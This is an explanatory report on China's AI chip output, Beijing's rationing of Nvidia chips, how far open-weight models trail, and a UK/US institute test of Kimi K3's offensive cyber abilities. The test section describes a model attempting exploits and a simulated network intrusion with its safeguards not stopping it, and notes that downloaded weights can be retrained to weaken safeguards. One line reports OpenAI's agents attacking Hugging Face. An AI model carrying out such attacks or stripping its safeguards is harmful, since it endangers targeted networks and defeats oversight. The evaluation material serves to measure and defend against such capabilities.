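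The new Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,000 × 8, or 8,000, about half an H100. The older 910C has no native 8-bit arithmetic. Its commonly quoted peak of 780 trillion 16-bit operations gives a TPP of 780 × 16, or 12,480, about 0.79 of an H100. With Epoch's estimate of how many of each chip Huawei will make in 2026, the total is about 880,000 H100s:

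| Chip | Source of memory | Units | TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory | 750,000 | 8,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 12,480 | 339,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 8,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 | 8,000 | 40,000 |
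| Total | | 1,500,000 | | 879,000 |

Epoch puts Nvidia's output at 23 million H100 equivalents. The calculation assumes every chip runs at peak speed. It leaves out memory, networking and software, which mostly favour Nvidia. Epoch calls its smuggling figures highly speculative, but even at the extremes of its estimates, Huawei's output is no more than 6% of Nvidia's.

Huawei's total could also be much lower. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* cites people who expected up to 1.6 million dies, or single pieces of silicon, in 2026, including inventory. The 910C and the 950 each contain two computing dies, so 1.6 million would make 800,000 chips. That would be about 2% of Nvidia's output. Epoch's higher figure matches a later Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship.

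Other Chinese companies add a little to Huawei's output. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* reports that only about one in five of Cambricon's dies is usable. Epoch assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of the AI computing power China produces, which would put China's annual production at about 1.1 million H100 equivalents. If the reported figure of 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong is right, those chips equal more than half of that, since an H200 has the same TPP as an H100.

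### The limits set by yield and memory

SMIC makes most of Huawei's new dies with older lithography machines, because export controls keep the best ones out of China. More of its dies have defects than TSMC's, and the problem gets worse as dies get larger. Epoch gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70%, meaning that 70% of the dies work. If defects are equally common everywhere on the wafer, the yield of a larger die is:

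yield = 0.7^(area ÷ 137)

Each computing die in the 910C measures about 665 square millimetres, which gives a yield of 18%. Huawei cut the 950's dies to about 400 square millimetres, which raises the yield to 35%. The 70% figure is only an assumption, but the comparison shows why Huawei might accept a newer chip with a lower TPP than the old one. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies before Washington found out, so SMIC's yields did not apply to those.

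SMIC is also slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into finished Ascend chips, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC. But SMIC probably has enough capacity. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend production ramp* estimates SMIC's capacity at 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and calculates that Huawei could make millions of Ascend dies a month with 20,000 or fewer of those wafers.

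The tighter limit is high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it before the American controls of December 2024, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has only begun to make its own. Huawei therefore gave the 950PR slower memory and designed it for processing prompts. Generating answers needs much faster memory because the chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly. The 950PR, which makes up half of Huawei's 2026 chips, is poorly suited to that work.

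Epoch estimates that Huawei would make about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028 if it had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, or 1% of Nvidia's output that year. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as its domestic supply, its output would rise to only 11% of Nvidia's. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could make 12–18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, still less than Nvidia's output in 2026.

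### Training and running models on Ascends

The 950DT has about the same memory bandwidth as the H100, although it does only half as much arithmetic. Nvidia's B300 does 6.75 times as much 4-bit arithmetic as the 950DT. If the 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch assumes, it offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as a $40,000 B300. A company that mainly runs models to answer users' questions may therefore find the 950DT decent value.

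Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascends, and a newer one links up to 8,192, compared with 72 chips in an Nvidia rack. In the largest systems, distant chips communicate over shared connections that can become congested, so performance depends heavily on software. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that more than 1,000 systems built from 910Cs are in use. At 384 chips each, that would be at least 384,000 chips, which is believable given Epoch's production figures.

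Software has been a serious problem for training. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek's later V4 model can run on Ascends, but that doesn't show DeepSeek trained it on them.

Huawei itself has had more success. In 2025 it reported training Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 Ascend chips. The published figures imply about 10^25 operations, roughly the threshold at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, said in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator entirely on Huawei hardware. So Ascend chips can train large models, at least with help from their designers. But Chinese laboratories still prefer Nvidia chips when they can get them, according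 to Epoch.

### Beijing's control over purchases

China's government is also keeping Nvidia chips out of the country. In August 2025, weeks after the United States agreed to license Nvidia's H20 chip again, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had urged companies not to use it, especially for government work. The next month, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another chip that Nvidia had made for China. By spring 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was saying that its market share in China had fallen to zero.

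Beijing then loosened its restrictions slightly. In July, *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that Beijing was set to allow limited purchases of the H200 to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", while still aiming for self-sufficiency. Nvidia then made $2.4 billion in licensed sales, but by November Beijing was again holding up deliveries.

Beijing seems to be rationing Nvidia chips, letting Chinese AI companies have some when the shortage becomes too painful, but not enough to stop buying from Huawei. So since the H200 rule, part of China's shortage has been Beijing's own choice rather than a result of American controls.

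### How far open-weight models trail

The latest general estimate, dated 29 May 2026 in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch measures the lag on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The average gap was 8 points. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the lag as slightly wider than in October 2025. Epoch's earlier estimate was three months.

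Individual models show a similar pattern. According to Epoch AI's table, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, slightly below the 153.5 that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier.

The lag may be longer in practice. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen. It found that public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied fully to Epoch's figure, open models would be nearly eight months behind. Some of the difference may arise because outside companies run the open models for testers, and a badly configured copy scores worse than the original.

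In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 made the gap with American models look much smaller. It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines nine tests of useful work, compared with 60 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. The next-best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, scored 51. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat both American models in a test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, as saying the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". That was a reasonable reading of those benchmarks, but a test of hacking ability a few days later gave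 a very different result. OpenAI also released Astra in September.

### The UK and US test of Kimi K3

The British and American testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and before it released the weights. They ran two main tests.

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The other test, called The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and tries to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt is limited to 100 million tokens, the small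 pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Much higher |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Full network attacks, out of 10 | 1 | Not reported | 6 and 7 for the two best |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind on both tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as an explanation. This is plausible, because a developer that trains on another model's answers learns little about tasks the other model refuses, and public American models usually refuse to write exploits. But the institutes didn't test this explanation.

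Kimi K3's one complete attack in ten attempts still matters because an attacker can try repeatedly. The result fits a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries seven times has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. A real company's network would usually be harder to attack, because the simulated network had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone gives it access.

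The institutes turned off the American models' external safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Kimi K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An ordinary criminal can't turn off OpenAI's safeguards, so he may get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses.

The institutes called the assessment preliminary, partly because the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests they could run. UK AISI planned to test the model on its wider set of cyber tasks once the weights were public.

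### Why nobody can recall published weights

Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so other companies can run the model on their own machines. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at 4 bits each the weights would be a file of about 1.4 terabytes, which a fast home internet connection can download in a few hours.

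Unlike a Fable 5 user, someone running a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 doesn't depend on the servers of its developer, Moonshot. Deleting the original file would not affect existing copies, and anyone who has one can make more. The licence may let Moonshot sue a business that breaks its terms, but Moonshot can't switch off the business's copy. A user can also train the model further to weaken its safeguards.

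Hardware still limits who can run such a large model. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so a company would need three servers just to hold the file. Most individuals can't afford that, but a medium-sized company could easily rent them. The 24 chips have a combined TPP of about 380,000, which is 3% of the November rule's threshold for data centres serving Chinese customers.

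Governments can make a published model harder to use by forbidding their own agencies to install it or ordering cloud companies not to host it. The EU can also restrict the sale of a dangerous model. These measures work on businesses that obey the law, but they don't remove copies of the model from criminals' servers.

### What Anthropic's customers could use

When Anthropic withdrew its two models in June, Kimi K3 was not yet available, so customers who wanted an open-weight model had to use a weaker one. Nobody has published how many switched. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit suggests that a substitute with a similar benchmark score may not be good enough for a company that has built its product around one model.

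European governments could not turn to a domestic developer, since none had a model as capable as Fable 5. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments in this position to negotiate guarantees of access, share computing power with neighbouring countries and keep open-weight models as a backup. A government that already runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep using it whatever the US or Chinese government decides.

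Open-weight models are a politically risky backup, because Chinese companies make the best ones. A French ministry that switched would replace an American model that the US government can cut off with a Chinese one that some officials may not trust. It would probably still run the model on American chips, and might need an American licence to buy more of them. The Chinese developer could also stop publishing its newest weights, though the ministry would keep those it had already downloaded.

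Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fight off an attack by OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Decoder.

### Do the controls slow China or speed up its self-sufficiency?

Supporters of the controls often point to how few chips China can make, while opponents point to how good Chinese models are. Both observations can be true, because a model's quality depends only partly on how many chips its country makes.

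Epoch's table shows that the link between training computing power and a model's score can be weak. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 operations. Its much less certain estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is 6.6 × 10^25, about 11 times as many. Yet GPT-5 scored only 1.8 points higher, well within the margin of error. A developer five months behind can copy published methods and train on other models' answers, so it needs less computing power to reach the same level.

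Even Huawei's small output would be enough for a very large training run. A tenth of its 2026 production equals about 88,000 H100s. Running at 30% of their peak 16-bit speed, those chips could perform 5 × 10^26 operations in a little over seven months. Epoch roughly estimates that xAI used that many operations to train Grok 4, one of the largest training runs in Epoch's table. DeepSeek's trouble with R2 suggests that reaching 30% would be hard, and the 950PR is a poor chip for training. But the shortage probably hurts Chinese companies more by limiting how many experiments they can run and customers they can serve than by preventing them from training one big model.

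The best evidence for the view that controls slow China is what Chinese companies and officials do when they have a choice. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after trying Huawei's Ascend chips. Beijing allowed H200 imports to relieve a training bottleneck, even though it wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. Huawei admits that its manufacturing capacity is limited. Epoch attributes much of Huawei's weakness to the controls on lithography machines and memory, which reduce the number and quality of the chips it makes.

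The opposing argument is that controls give Huawei customers it would otherwise have lost to Nvidia. Those customers find faults in its chips and software, and Huawei uses their feedback to make improvements that attract more customers. DeepSeek already gives Huawei this kind of feedback, according to Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»*, which relays a Wall Street Journal article. The Reporter.gr article also cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that Chinese companies will have 86% of China's AI chip market in 2030, up from less than half in 2025. Huawei says its next chip, the Ascend 960, is nine months ahead of schedule.

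Market share is weak evidence that China has enough chips. If Beijing blocked all foreign chips, Chinese suppliers would have 100% of the market, but Chinese AI companies would have less computing power. The feedback argument is stronger, but Epoch thinks that the process has barely begun and that Huawei's software is still years behind Nvidia's.

It's also hard to know what Beijing would have done without the controls. It wanted its own chip industry years before October 2022, and it kept restricting Nvidia's chips after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell them, so lifting the controls now is unlikely to restore China's old dependence on the company. But years of American restrictions probably helped persuade Beijing that relying on Nvidia was dangerous.

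Up to 2030, the evidence that controls reduce China's computing power is much stronger than the evidence that they increase it. After that, Huawei is counting on stacking computing dies on top of each other to make up for SMIC's older machines. It plans to do this in an Ascend chip in 2030. American controls don't cover many of the tools it needs to bond the layers. Besi, a Dutch company that makes such tools, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of that year.

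Kimi K3 is poor evidence of whether export controls work. Its quality doesn't show that Huawei's chips are good, since Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips bought legally, rented abroad or smuggled. The rented supply may now shrink. Singh reports in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* that after the November rule, sellers told smaller cloud companies to drop Chinese customers entirely if they wanted more chips, which goes beyond what the rule requires. If that lasts, how far Chinese models lag over the next year or two will be a better test of what the controls can do.

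### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Opponents of controls on AI models often compare them with American controls on encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Companies could generally export mass-market programs only if their keys were 40 bits or shorter. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, and in 1997 a graduate student used a network of university computers to find the right one in three and a half hours.

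The controls did not keep strong encryption in the United States. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years without bringing charges. His supporters later printed the program's source code in books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The US government dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000.

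Published weights spread much as encryption software did, so the comparison works well for a model like Kimi K3. It fails for chips. A few programmers could write good encryption software from published mathematics and run it on a home computer, but training a frontier model requires chips and machines that a government can restrict.

The comparison with encryption is also weaker for closed models, because strong encryption stays useful for decades while an AI model falls behind within months. Once foreigners had a program with 128-bit keys, the United States had little left to withhold. But a government that keeps only the newest AI models from foreigners can maintain a small lead, as long as developers keep the weights secret. A four-month lead might give defenders time to fix software flaws before attackers have a model that can find them.

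### Rivals to GPS

The American military runs GPS, and until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 metres. Other governments worried that it could reduce the accuracy again or cut them off in a war. China approved its own system, BeiDou, in 1994 and completed worldwide coverage in 2020. The European Union approved Galileo in 2002, despite American objections, and began offering services in 2016.

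The Europeans went ahead with Galileo even though Washington had restored the accuracy of the GPS signal two years earlier. Once a government fears losing access to something important, regaining that access may not persuade it to give up on an alternative. Beijing's response to the H200 looks similar. After June 2026, European governments have a stronger reason to want their own AI models than they had to want Galileo, because this time Washington actually cut them off.

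But European and Chinese users could keep using GPS for free while their governments spent 14 and 26 years on replacements, and many phones now use several systems at once. Chinese AI companies can't use Nvidia's newest chips while they wait for replacements, and Beijing limits even the older ones so that Huawei will have customers. Latecomers can also catch up in navigation because a system is good enough once it can place a driver on the right street. Nvidia keeps improving its chips, and Epoch expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in arithmetic per chip to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027.
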